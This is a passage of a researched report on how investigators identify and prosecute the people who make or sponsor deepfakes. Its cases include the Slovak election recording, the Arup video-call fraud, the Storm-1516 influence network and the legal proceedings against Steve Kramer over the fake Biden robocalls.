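In October 2026, Delhi police arrested a man for allegedly circulating a video that appeared to show a man in police uniform misbehaving with a woman at a protest. People had shared the video as security-camera footage since 3 October. In Webindia123's *Delhi*, a senior officer says the arrested man ran the channel showing the video, but does not explain how police connected the channel to him.

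Running the channel would make the man a distributor. The claim that he also made the video comes from the same officer, who said the man had admitted using AI tools to turn protesters against the police. Indian law generally bars prosecutors from using a confession to a police officer as evidence against the accused, so they will probably need other evidence, perhaps from the phone that police seized.

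The police were investigating an accusation against themselves, which is another reason for caution. Three women who identified themselves as journalists had complained that officers manhandled and sexually harassed them at the protest on the same day. Their complaints don't make the video genuine, but independent analysis of the file would be more persuasive than the word of the police. The police were still looking into the man's funding and possible accomplices, so they had not ruled out a separate sponsor.

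### A conviction in Australia

Unlike Darien, Antonio Rotondo went to trial, and an Australian jury found him guilty of 17 offenses: 11 of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material. He had used online software to make women and girls in photographs from the internet appear naked. His victims included students at a Brisbane private school and participants in Brisbane Fashion Week.

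Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) does not explain how police first identified the creator, but he did little to hide. He published some of the images on websites he ran and emailed others to the school's administration. At the trial, prosecutors played a recorded police interview in which he said making deepfakes was "fun" and compared it to having "X-ray vision glasses". The interview was strong evidence that he had made the images as well as posted them.

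Rotondo was living in the Philippines when he committed the offenses. Police arrested him in October 2023 after he traveled to Australia's Gold Coast. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison in 2026. He had spent that long in custody awaiting trial, and he remained in custody on other charges.

### South Korean cases before and after Telegram cooperated

For years the messaging app Telegram rarely answered South Korean police requests to identify users, so victims of sexual deepfakes had little hope of a conventional investigation. In one case, several women connected with Seoul National University complained to different police stations, which suspended or closed their investigations because they could not identify the offenders.

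An activist, Won Eun-ji, spent about two years in the offenders' chats posing as a man. She gained the trust of one of the ringleaders and lured him to a place where police arrested him in April 2024. He was a graduate of the university. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, which an appeals court reduced to nine.

In September 2024, a month after French authorities arrested Telegram's chief executive, the company announced it would disclose the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules in response to valid legal requests. The following January, Seoul police arrested Kim Nok-wan, the leader of a Telegram group called the Vigilantes. The group had sexually exploited more than 200 people, and its crimes included making and sharing deepfakes. Police said it was the first time Telegram had given South Korean investigators data for a criminal case. In November 2025, a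 court sentenced Kim to life in prison for crimes much graver than making deepfakes.

Telegram's cooperation gave police a lead they could pursue from their desks, whereas Won had needed two years of deception. But the two investigations are not a controlled comparison, because the Vigilantes' crimes were more serious and police may have worked harder on them for that reason. A phone number from Telegram would also be much less useful against someone like the suspect in Murcia, who had hundreds of lines in other people's names.

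### Comparing the decisive evidence

| Case | Maker | Separate sponsor | Main evidence against the person | Watermark or provenance data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikesville | Dazhon Darien | None known | Email account's recovery number and network address; later, his phone | None reported | Convicted on an Alford plea; four months in jail |
| Murcia | The suspect, according to police | None reported | His real face on camera | None reported | Arrested |
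| Delhi | The channel's operator, according to police | Under investigation | Control of the channel; alleged admission to police | None reported | Arrested |
| Australia | Antonio Rotondo | None reported | His own websites; recorded police interview | None reported | Convicted by a jury; two years in prison |
| Seoul National University | Members of a Telegram network | None known | Activist's infiltration of the chats | None reported | Ringleader convicted; nine years after appeal |
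| Vigilantes | Members of Kim Nok-wan's group | Kim directed members | Telegram data, alongside other police work | None reported | Kim convicted; life in prison |

These cases suggest only that police can often identify a maker who talks or is careless with accounts and devices, even if the file contains no useful mark. They do not need to know which generator was used first. In Pikesville, forensic analysis of the audio helped prove that an offense had taken place, and evidence from outside the file identified the offender.

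These cases are a poor test of whether watermarks and provenance data are useful. Four of the six predate the Chinese, Indian, European and Californian marking laws, so investigators may have had no mark to read. The Delhi case is a better test, because India's rules took effect more than seven months before the video appeared. Police mentioned no embedded identifier, but they already had a suspect and may not have looked for one.

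The cases are also of little help in finding a sponsor who hires someone else. Darien and Rotondo made their own fakes, so proving who had made them was enough. In New Hampshire, investigators had to connect Kramer to a recording that Carpenter had made, and they could because the two men had left emails and a payment record. If the Delhi police find that somebody paid for the video, they will need similar evidence.

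### Why solved cases are a biased sample

A list of solved cases overrepresents the offenders who are easiest to catch. Darien worked with his victim, Eiswert, who named him on the day the clip began to circulate. A stranger in another country could have made the same recording from a public speech, and Eiswert would have had no suspect to name. Even Rotondo, who worked from abroad and chose many of his victims online, published on his own websites and then traveled to the country where police wanted him.

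Some cases come to light only because someone close to the suspect finds the files. According to KSL's *AI chief technology officer accused of creating deepfakes of friends and children*, a Utah woman reported finding AI-generated sexual abuse images on her ex-husband's computer and Google Drive. Police obtained a warrant for the Google account and arrested him in July 2026. They did not have to trace an image from the internet back to him. He had not been convicted as of that report. Someone whose files were never found would not appear in the sample.

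The distortion can be large. Suppose that people who know their victims make 200 of every 1,000 fakes and strangers make 800. If police solve 40% of the first group and 2% of the second, they solve 80 cases involving acquaintances and 16 involving strangers. Acquaintances then account for 83% of the solved cases but only 20% of the fakes. Someone who studied only the 96 solved cases would conclude that asking the victim for a suspect nearly always works, even though police solved fewer than 10% of all cases.

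Publicity adds to the bias, since police announce arrests much more readily than stalled investigations. To measure how often ordinary police work succeeds, researchers would need to start with every fake that victims report and follow each complaint to its end, including those police abandon, as several South Korean stations did before Won intervened.

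## Fakes whose sponsor was never named or cannot be reached

In three of the best-known deepfake cases, the authorities had not identified a sponsor as of their latest public statements. The cases were a faked recording of a Slovak politician, an impersonation of the US secretary of state, and a video call used to take HK$200 million from the engineering firm Arup. Attribution failed at a different stage in each case. Researchers and governments have named several people allegedly involved in fakes linked to the Russian state, but most of them live in Russia, where Western police cannot arrest them.

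### The Šimečka recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The voices talked about buying votes from the Roma community, according to the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Slovakia*. Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied that the recording was authentic, but it went viral (De Nadal and Jančárik, *Beyond the deepfake hype*, 2024). Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico, won the election.

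VSquare, a network of investigative journalists, describes a recording with poor-quality sound, played over a still picture of the two speakers with subtitles. A data analyst confirmed that the recording was fake, but VSquare found it very difficult to determine how it was made. Because investigators had not identified the generator, they had no AI company to ask for account records.

The distribution route looked more promising because some of the distributors were public figures. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* names two, the former judge Harabin and the former member of parliament Peter Marček. But unlike telephone companies, people who share a clip have no duty to say where they got it. They may have copied it from a stranger's post, or received it in a private message they then deleted.

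Slovak law also made public appeals harder. It bans campaigning for 48 hours before an election, and The Dial reports that this prevented the media and the government from publishing specific statements about the recording. The Slovak police could post only a general warning about AI fakes, whereas New Hampshire's attorney general asked voters for details of the fake Biden calls within a day.

Tódová wanted the police to investigate but doubted that they had the means or the will to trace the clip, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. A prosecutor decided to investigate, but no result seems to have become public.

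IPI, a press freedom organization, blames "pro-Russian actors". The Russian government had a motive, because Fico had promised to oppose sanctions on Russia and end military aid to Ukraine. But any Slovak who wanted Fico to win also had a motive, and a motive that millions of people share is very weak evidence against any of them.

### The fake Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025, somebody opened a Signal account with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impersonator used AI to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. These details come from a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The cable suggested that the impersonator wanted access to information or accounts, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using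 AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*.

In this case, investigators knew the platform and the account from the start, but not who was behind it. Signal users can enter anything as a display name. This account's display name resembled an official email address, but ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the address did not work, so investigators had no mailbox to search. Signal requires a phone number to register, and investigators could trace that number to a telephone company, but if it was prepaid, the company might not be able to identify the user.

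As of July 2025, US authorities had not identified the impersonator, and Fortune (2025) reported that the State Department was still investigating. The government may have known more than it disclosed, since intelligence agencies often keep a name secret to protect the source that supplied it.

The FBI had already warned that spring about people impersonating senior officials by text and voice message, and in May somebody had used AI to impersonate Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, as Biometric Update reports. If the same person carried out the Wiles impersonation and this one, a mistake in either could expose them. But the resemblance is poor evidence of a connection, because anyone who read about the first could have copied it.

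### The video call that deceived Arup

In January 2024, a finance employee at Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He joined a video conference with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues, and then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totaled about US$26 million.

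The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, explains how the police think the fraud worked. The fraudsters made the conference in advance from public video clips and recordings of the executive's voice. Nobody on the call interacted with the employee, and the fraudsters found an excuse to end the meeting and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. This also protected them from the kind of accident that exposed the man in Murcia.

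Police had an unusually good lead because all five accounts were at local banks, which should have had a name and an identity document for each. But the police have not said who held the accounts. Fraudsters often use accounts that other people have sold or lent to them, or that they opened with stolen documents, and they can move the money on before anyone complains. In this case, all 15 transfers had gone through by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

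Police said in early February that they had made no arrests. In *Hong Kong-Based Multinational Company Loses $25 Mln In Deepfake Scam*, RTTNews reported six arrests, perhaps confusing this case with another. Police were still investigating in June, and no confirmed arrest seems to have followed.

Hong Kong police did solve other deepfake frauds in this period. In August 2023 they arrested nine people, including the suspected mastermind, over loan applications made with face-swapping software. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ21* describes a much larger case from October 2024, in which police arrested 27 people in a triad-run syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating scams. The losses exceeded HK$360 million.

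Police intelligence led to the arrests in both solved cases. The Arup case and another fake-executive fraud in May 2024 came to light after the victims had paid, and the government's December 2024 reply mentions no arrests in either. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but one is plausible because police who are already watching a gang know the people before they discover the fakes, whereas police who start from a victim's report have to work through the whole chain.

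### Linking fakes to a network

A Russian influence campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516 has spread deepfakes and staged videos since at least August 2023. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analyzed 77 of the campaign's operations in a May 2025 report. Members of the US Congress repeated one of the campaign's false stories, that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts for $75 million.

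Storm-1516 usually spreads a story in three stages. A disposable or paid account posts a video, often presented as a whistleblower's testimony. A news site in Africa or the Middle East may then publish an article about it, which makes the story look independently reported. Finally, pro-Russian influencers and fake news sites cite the article and spread the video.

No operator has publicly confessed to running Storm-1516, so researchers look for signs that the same people are behind different accounts and websites. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, ranks such signs by how hard they are to explain as coincidences. A shared advertising account or author profile is strong evidence, a shared server address or page design is supporting evidence, and a shared hosting company proves nothing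 by itself if the company is popular.

DFRLab examined 18 Armenian-language websites that other researchers had attributed to Storm-1516. The images on all 18 had short, random-looking names that used the same restricted set of letters and numbers, although the sites had 16 different designs. None of 43 other Armenian news sites used such names. One custom publishing tool probably supplied all 18 sites.

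Timing strengthened the evidence of a connection. On 13 May 2026, the same image file appeared on 15 of the sites within 45 minutes, and after that none of the sites used the old naming pattern. Independent editors might choose the same picture on the same day, but they would be unlikely to all change how they named their files at the same time.

The evidence from language is weaker. On three sites from a separate group, DFRLab found untranslated Russian words, some with Armenian grammatical endings, in otherwise fluent Armenian articles. It concluded that the operators were probably Russian speakers using automatic translation. But an operator who spoke no Russian could have run the same Russian text through the software. Someone could also plant such mistakes. Virus Bulletin's *The attribution story of WhisperGate* (2025), a set of conference slides about a Russian cyberattack, lists language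 and timing as useful clues but warns that attackers leave false ones to incriminate other groups.

Storm-1516's operators have also spread false stories about who runs influence operations. In March 2024 they circulated a claim that the US State Department was running Doppelgänger, another Russian operation.

Reused accounts can connect one operation to another. VIGINUM found that accounts it linked with high confidence to Project Lakhta, also known as the Internet Research Agency, were the first to post at least two of Storm-1516's stories. The agency was the Russian "troll factory" founded by the late businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Storm-1516 had also promoted two websites that VIGINUM attributed to Lakhta, and doing so would have been difficult without coordination.

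DFRLab applied the same website tests to Turkish news outlets that had published some of the stories about Armenia and found no sign of a common operator. This makes its positive results more convincing, because it shows that the tests don't link every group of sites.

Investigators can establish that a network exists without knowing who owns it. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, names clusters of related activity without needing to know who is responsible. DFRLab states that its evidence of the websites' common origin does not by itself tie them to Storm-1516 or to a named operator.

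### From the network to John Mark Dougan

The most firmly identified participant in Storm-1516 is John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who went into exile in Russia in 2016. VIGINUM holds him responsible for registering and maintaining CopyCop, a group of at least 293 websites, many of them designed to look like local news outlets.

Dougan's older websites linked him to the fake news sites. From 2017 he registered several in his own name or under his pseudonym, "badvolf", including one that sold computer hardware. These were on the same small group of servers as the first fake news sites, two of which spread Storm-1516's earliest stories. A later French-language site, infosindependants.fr, shared a server address with at least eleven others linked to Dougan, including one that promoted his professional services. A shared address is weak evidence when a commercial host has put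 thousands of unrelated customers on one server, but it is much stronger when there are only a dozen sites and several openly belong to the same man.

Dougan has attributed some of the websites to Mike Jones, an American influencer in Russia whose site Dougan used to host. The two have since fallen out, and Jones has debunked several Storm-1516 fakes. It would be strange for the person running the network to do that, but the debunking does not establish who registered each site.

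VIGINUM considers it proven that Dougan used CopyCop to spread Storm-1516's stories, but says only that he may also help to create the stories and videos. Even if he does both, he is not necessarily the sponsor.

### Who paid

The main evidence about the money comes from leaked documents from a European intelligence service, which the Washington Post reported on in October 2024. According to the documents, Yury Khoroshenky transferred money to Dougan's bank account from April 2022. The documents allegedly show that Khoroshenky is an officer in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. He also reportedly met regularly with Dougan and Valery Korovin, the director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank.

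On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the think tank and Korovin for directing and subsidizing deepfakes about candidates in that year's presidential election. It also said the GRU had coordinated and supported the think tank's operations, but did not name Khoroshenky.

VIGINUM looked for independent confirmation and found the program of a 2022 Moscow conference, attended by Dougan and Korovin, which listed the think tank's deputy director under a very similar name. Leaked personal data also gave the GRU's headquarters as the address of a Yury Khoroshenky. VIGINUM still calls him only a "potential officer", and it could not confirm that he, Unit 29155 or the think tank was directly involved in Storm-1516.

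Its caution is reasonable. The Treasury and the Washington Post agree about the GRU and the think tank, but they may have relied on the same intelligence, which would make them a single source. Outsiders cannot check whether they did.

People use the word "attribution" for identifying the network, the operator and whoever paid, even though the evidence for each is very different:

| Source of the conclusion | Network | Operator | Who directed or paid |
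|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Likely an offshoot of the Internet Research Agency | Possibly the agency's veterans in St. Petersburg | None reported |
| Documents obtained by the Washington Post | Storm-1516 | Dougan, among others | Khoroshenky, a suspected GRU officer |
| US Treasury | Deepfakes about the 2024 US election | Center for Geopolitical Expertise | The same center, with GRU support |
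| VIGINUM | 77 operations by Storm-1516 | Dougan's role confirmed | Could not confirm the officer, his unit or the think tank |
| DFRLab | Two groups of websites, each with a common origin | None named | Some promoters possibly paid, by an unidentified person |

Researchers often attach a confidence level to such conclusions. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts the scale used by American intelligence agencies, reserves "high confidence" for judgments that rest on consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources and leave few gaps. The label describes the evidence and does not correspond to a fixed probability. Each label also applies to only one claim. For example, VIGINUM's high confidence that CopyCop's operators registered a fake French campaign website does not imply high confidence that the GRU paid for it.

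Government announcements can omit these distinctions. In *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), published the same day as VIGINUM's report, the French Foreign Ministry states as fact that Russia created Storm-1516. In the next paragraph, it describes the operation as "reportedly linked" to people close to the Russian government.

### How intermediaries hide the sponsor

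There is also evidence of payments to the people who spread the fakes. VIGINUM has high confidence that Storm-1516 pays the foreign news sites that publish its stories. One of them, The South African, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 for an article claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. An American influencer known as AlphaFox78 told CNN that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin activist in Australia, had paid him $100 per post.

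Some promoters seem to be ordinary marketing accounts. Before Hungary's 2026 election, researchers at Clemson University found a network of commercial accounts, many with links to Nigeria or other parts of Africa, that had switched from promotional posts to Storm-1516's political stories. DFRLab found at least seven of the same accounts spreading stories about Armenia, and has moderate confidence that some accounts in the Armenian campaigns received money.

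If an investigator asked any of these people who had paid them, even an honest answer might be almost useless. The South African could name the intermediary, who might know only another intermediary. The chain crosses several countries, and each person in it needs to know only who paid them. In New Hampshire the chain was short, and an American regulator could demand records from each company in it.

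An intermediary can be out of reach even when his name and address are publicly known. Boikov has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since December 2022, and international law generally prevents Australian police from entering a consulate's offices without permission.

### Acting against people abroad

A government that cannot arrest a sponsor can still impose sanctions. American sanctions freeze the sponsor's assets in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with the sponsor. Sanctions would hurt someone who depends on American banks or web hosts much more than a think tank in Moscow that does not.

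The sanctions of December 2024 did not visibly slow Storm-1516. According to the dates in VIGINUM's list, the operation launched nine stories in the 64 days up to the sanctions and twelve in the 64 days after. Each period included a major election, first in the United States and then in Germany, so the comparison is fairly even. But it covers only about two months on each side, and nobody knows how many stories there would have been without sanctions.

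Prosecutors can also indict someone who is abroad. In September 2024, the United States charged five more people over WhisperGate, a destructive cyberattack on Ukraine (Jennings, 2024, *Russian 'WhisperGate' Hacks*). *The attribution story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) attributes the attack to Unit 29155, to which Khoroshenky allegedly belongs. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so such a charge mainly makes foreign travel risky for the accused. Because the case concerned hacking, it offers little evidence about whether an indictment would deter someone who commissions fakes.

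Companies can remove the accounts and websites themselves. Around the start of 2024, Western hosting companies blocked several of Dougan's older domains. According to the Washington Post's documents, he may then have turned to the think tank and the GRU for help setting up a new server. On one day that May, he registered at least 84 new domains. If the documents are right, blocking the sites did not stop him but made him rely more on his alleged sponsors, and such contact can leave evidence.

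Public naming had no obvious effect on the number of operations either. Storm-1516 continued after France condemned it in May 2025, and DFRLab documented 45 campaigns against Armenia alone between June 2025 and June 2026, ahead of the country's parliamentary election. VIGINUM and DFRLab may count operations differently, so their figures cannot be used to tell whether the pace rose.

Being named did change how CopyCop's operators worked. VIGINUM reports that they stopped making mistakes that researchers had described in public. They hid more of their servers behind Cloudflare, which conceals a website's real address, and gave nearly every site a different template. When DFRLab examined a group of English- and French-language sites in 2026, no two shared an advertising or analytics account, although ten still had enough in common to link them. Publishing the best clues therefore shows operators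 what to fix, but withholding them means readers have to take the attribution on trust.

Police can sometimes reach suspects abroad. In April 2026, Dubai police, the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security cooperated in a raid on cryptocurrency scam centers that led to at least 276 arrests, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). The announcement does not say that these scams used deepfakes, but similar cooperation could reach the people who defrauded Arup. It is much less likely to reach Storm-1516, because the Russian government would have to help investigate an operation it is accused of supporting.

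### Tracing fakes in the 2026 elections

Three weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the FBI warned that fraudsters were using AI to imitate candidates and campaigns to collect fake donations and personal data. Markovic (2026) reports in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* that X announced it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected influence operations linked to Iran, Russia and China. One operator may control thousands of accounts, and X's figure does not show how many fakes the accounts posted or whether X identified anyone who ran or paid for them.

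DFRLab chose the 45 campaigns in its Armenian figures because researchers had connected them to Storm-1516, so the figures don't measure how often attribution succeeds. DFRLab has no count of the fakes that researchers failed to connect to any network, and it did not trace any of the 45 campaigns to a named person who paid for it.

Some police forces do not keep the counts needed to calculate a success rate, even for serious crimes. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ11* reports 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026, but the police did not record how many involved AI.

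## What happens once the sponsor is named

Steve Kramer lived in the United States and admitted within five weeks that he had commissioned the fake Biden robocall. The FCC fined him $6 million, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of 22 criminal charges, and a federal judge ordered him to pay three voters a total of $22,500. In November 2025 he was refusing to pay either amount. His admission settled who the sponsor was, but his liability still depended on what each law prohibited.

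### The FCC's fine

The FCC relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act, so the offense was displaying Kathleen Sullivan's phone number. It noted that a violation doesn't depend on what the caller says, but treated the cloned voice and the script as evidence of Kramer's intent.

Intent to defraud is easier to prove than fraud, because fraud ordinarily requires a victim who acted on the lie. The FCC had to show only that Kramer knowingly misrepresented something important and meant to deceive people, not that any voter had stayed home. It also concluded that he meant to harm Sullivan, because he expected people to call her back.

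FCC staff verified 3,000 of the 9,581 calls. For each verified call, the Commission doubled its usual $1,000 penalty because Kramer's conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. At the same rate, fines for all the calls would have totaled about $19.2 million.

The order doesn't specify a standard of proof, although regulators generally need a preponderance of the evidence. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the proposed fine, but he offered no defense. If he doesn't pay, the FCC can refer the case to the Justice Department, which would have to sue him. The Communications Act entitles him to a fresh trial in such a suit, so he could still contest the facts.

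### Who "initiated" the calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that the restriction covers AI-generated voices. The Act applies to whoever "initiates" a call, which is harder to determine when one person orders a call and another places it.

Under a test the FCC adopted in 2015, responsibility for a call depends on all the circumstances. Someone who never dials a number can still be responsible if they are so involved in placing the call that they should count as having initiated it. One factor is how far they willfully enabled fraudulent spoofing. Kramer easily meets this test, because he supplied the recording and the list of voters, set the time and chose the false number.

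The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), written by a magistrate judge in the civil suit, reaches the same result by different reasoning. It defines initiating a call as taking the steps to physically place it, which Kramer did not do. But it holds him liable for the acts of Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation because they were his agents.

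Voice Broadcasting fits either definition. Life told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting had "initiated 9,581 calls" using its equipment. Lingo is less obvious because it only carried traffic for a customer. Its $1 million settlement concerned how it had signed the calls, and the voters' claims against it ended by agreement before the court decided whether it had initiated any calls.

Paul Carpenter, who made the recording, probably did not initiate the calls. He knew when Kramer planned to launch them, but he did not choose the recipients or the false number, and he did not transmit the message. The voters did not sue him. Someone can therefore make the fake voice for an illegal robocall without breaking the law on robocalls, though other laws might apply if they knew what it was for.

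### The acquittal

In May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate. Prosecutors based the charges on calls to 13 residents of four counties. The cases went to a single trial in Belknap County in June 2025, with 11 charges of each kind, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

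Kramer testified that he had arranged the calls as a warning about AI, and described them as his "one good deed this year". Each felony carried up to seven years in prison. As Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, his lawyers argued that neither law covered what he had done:

- The Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary, so it was a meaningless straw poll and the voter suppression law didn't apply.
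- The recording never mentioned Biden's name, and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, so Kramer had not impersonated a candidate.

The first argument is hard to accept, since voters cast real ballots in an election run by the state, and the party later seated New Hampshire's delegates. The second is stronger because it depends on the wording of a criminal law. Ramer writes that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense, but juries don't give reasons, and some jurors may instead have doubted that the defendant meant to stop anyone from voting.

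### The civil suit

The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters sued in March 2024 under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state election laws. One state law requires prerecorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who paid for them. The other prohibits knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from. The plaintiffs had to prove their claims by a preponderance of the evidence.

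The plaintiffs' lawyers struggled even to deliver the lawsuit to Kramer. By April 2024, they had made seven unsuccessful visits to addresses in New York, Louisiana and Florida, according to CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won’t ‘get anywhere’*. Kramer told the reporter that he had never seen the lawsuit and that it would fail.

Kramer still did not respond after the plaintiffs showed that they had served him, so the court entered a default. A defendant in default concedes the facts alleged in the complaint, so the judge did not have to weigh competing evidence. The magistrate judge did, however, use the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence that Kramer had acted knowingly, which increased the damages.

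All three voters had realized that the caller wasn't Biden and had voted, but they could still recover damages because the laws set fixed amounts for each violation. The magistrate judge recommended $2,500 per voter, tripled to $7,500. The Center Square reports that the district judge accepted the recommendation in November 2025. The League of Women Voters says the judgment also bars Kramer from running deceptive AI robocall campaigns in any American election.

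Life and Voice Broadcasting had settled in May 2025, agreeing to adopt a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters. Kramer refused to pay. In the Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*, he says he never responded because a jury had already acquitted him. But the court entered the default in 2024, before the acquittal in June 2025.

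| | FCC penalty | Criminal trial | Civil suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did he knowingly cause a false number to appear, intending to defraud or harm? | Did he commit voter suppression or impersonate a candidate? | Did he try to intimidate voters, call without consent and hide the call's origin? |
| Standard of proof | Not stated; generally a preponderance | Beyond reasonable doubt | Preponderance, but the default conceded the facts |
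| Did he present a defense? | No | Yes | No |
| Outcome | $6 million fine | Acquitted on all 22 charges | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide injunction |
| Paid as of November 2025 | No; he refused | Nothing owed | No; he refused |

### Why he could be fined and acquitted

The simplest explanation is that a criminal jury needs more proof than a regulator. The magistrate judge gives this as one reason the acquittal did not block the civil suit. An acquittal means prosecutors failed to prove a charge beyond reasonable doubt, so the same facts can still meet a lower standard under a different law.

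The higher standard of proof in Kramer's criminal trial explains less about his acquittal than it seems to, because he admitted arranging the calls. A jury certain of every fact about the calls could still have acquitted him if it thought the laws did not cover them. The FCC didn't have to decide whether the primary counted as an election or whether Biden was a candidate, because the caller ID falsely showed Sullivan's number either way.

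Kramer defended himself only in the criminal trial. The FCC quoted him in its order comparing himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws, and it treated such statements as a sign that he felt no remorse. But he never developed this justification for the calls in a response to the proposed fine or in the civil suit. He might have lost anyway, since someone who stages a deception as a warning still intends people to believe it. Even so, the fine and the civil judgment are weaker evidence than they appear of how a contested case would end.

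### Signed advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The sponsors of many AI-generated political advertisements do not try to hide. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections through 11 October, with $137 million spent on them, mostly by Republicans. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that spending had reached $187 million by one count.

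Fortune reported in October 2026 that more than 70% of the 220 ads did not disclose their use of AI. An ad can omit that disclosure and still name its sponsor, as federal rules generally require of political ads. Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned political committee, ran ads showing fabricated scenes of Senator Jon Ossoff receiving beauty treatments. Viewers could learn who had paid for the ads, but the ads did not mention AI, and Georgia law did not require them to.

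Other sponsors disclosed both their identity and their use of AI. In Michigan, Front Line Action ran an ad that showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a card reading "Death to America". The ad included written and spoken notices that it used AI. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, had an AI version of her opponent announce that AI had created the ad.

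Disclosure does not necessarily make such an ad harmless. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, cites Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who says these ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake.

Four states prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require some form of disclosure, Solender reports, but no federal law specifically regulates them. Walker describes how some of the people depicted have responded:

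- Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate in Wisconsin, sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a letter demanding that he stop posting AI videos that put false statements in her mouth. He replied with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".
- Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against Dan Patrick, her opponent for lieutenant governor of Texas, over an AI ad showing her in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". His campaign removed the ads, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody".
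- Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to Michael Lee, a state senator in North Carolina, which has no law against AI in campaign ads.

In each dispute, the candidate knew whom to accuse. Goodwin's complaint depended partly on timing, because the Texas law applies within 30 days of an election and she argued that the period should be counted back from the start of early voting. Walker reports no court ruling in any of the three disputes.

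### Free speech and state deepfake laws

Some courts have been unsympathetic to state deepfake laws. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody campaign ad in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". California then passed two deepfake laws, and Kohls challenged them in federal court.

California's AB 2839 banned maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content in the months around an election, and required parodies to carry a prominent label. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that narrower measures would not work. The law went beyond defamation by covering fakes that were merely likely to hurt a candidate's chances,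 and the judge thought opponents could answer many fakes with their own speech.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. Mendez ruled the same month that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. His rulings don't bind judges in other states.

Kohls had less success challenging a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. She concluded that the law did not threaten Kohls, because it covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. She also concluded that a state legislator who had joined the suit had waited too long.

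Laws that require sponsors to identify themselves have fared better in court. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld disclosure rules for political ads. But courts also strongly protect anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets as applied to a woman who had handed out her own. In *Ex parte Stafford* (2024), Texas's highest criminal court struck down a ban on misrepresenting the source of a campaign communication.

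The Texas ruling matters for Kramer's case because New Hampshire's law on misrepresenting the origin of a call raises a similar question. Kramer defaulted, so he never asked the federal court to consider that question. His false caller ID would still have been a problem under the federal law that the FCC used.

### The petition to allow AI-voiced political calls

On 31 August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent. The request covers AI-generated voices and applies to noncommercial political callers in general, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026).

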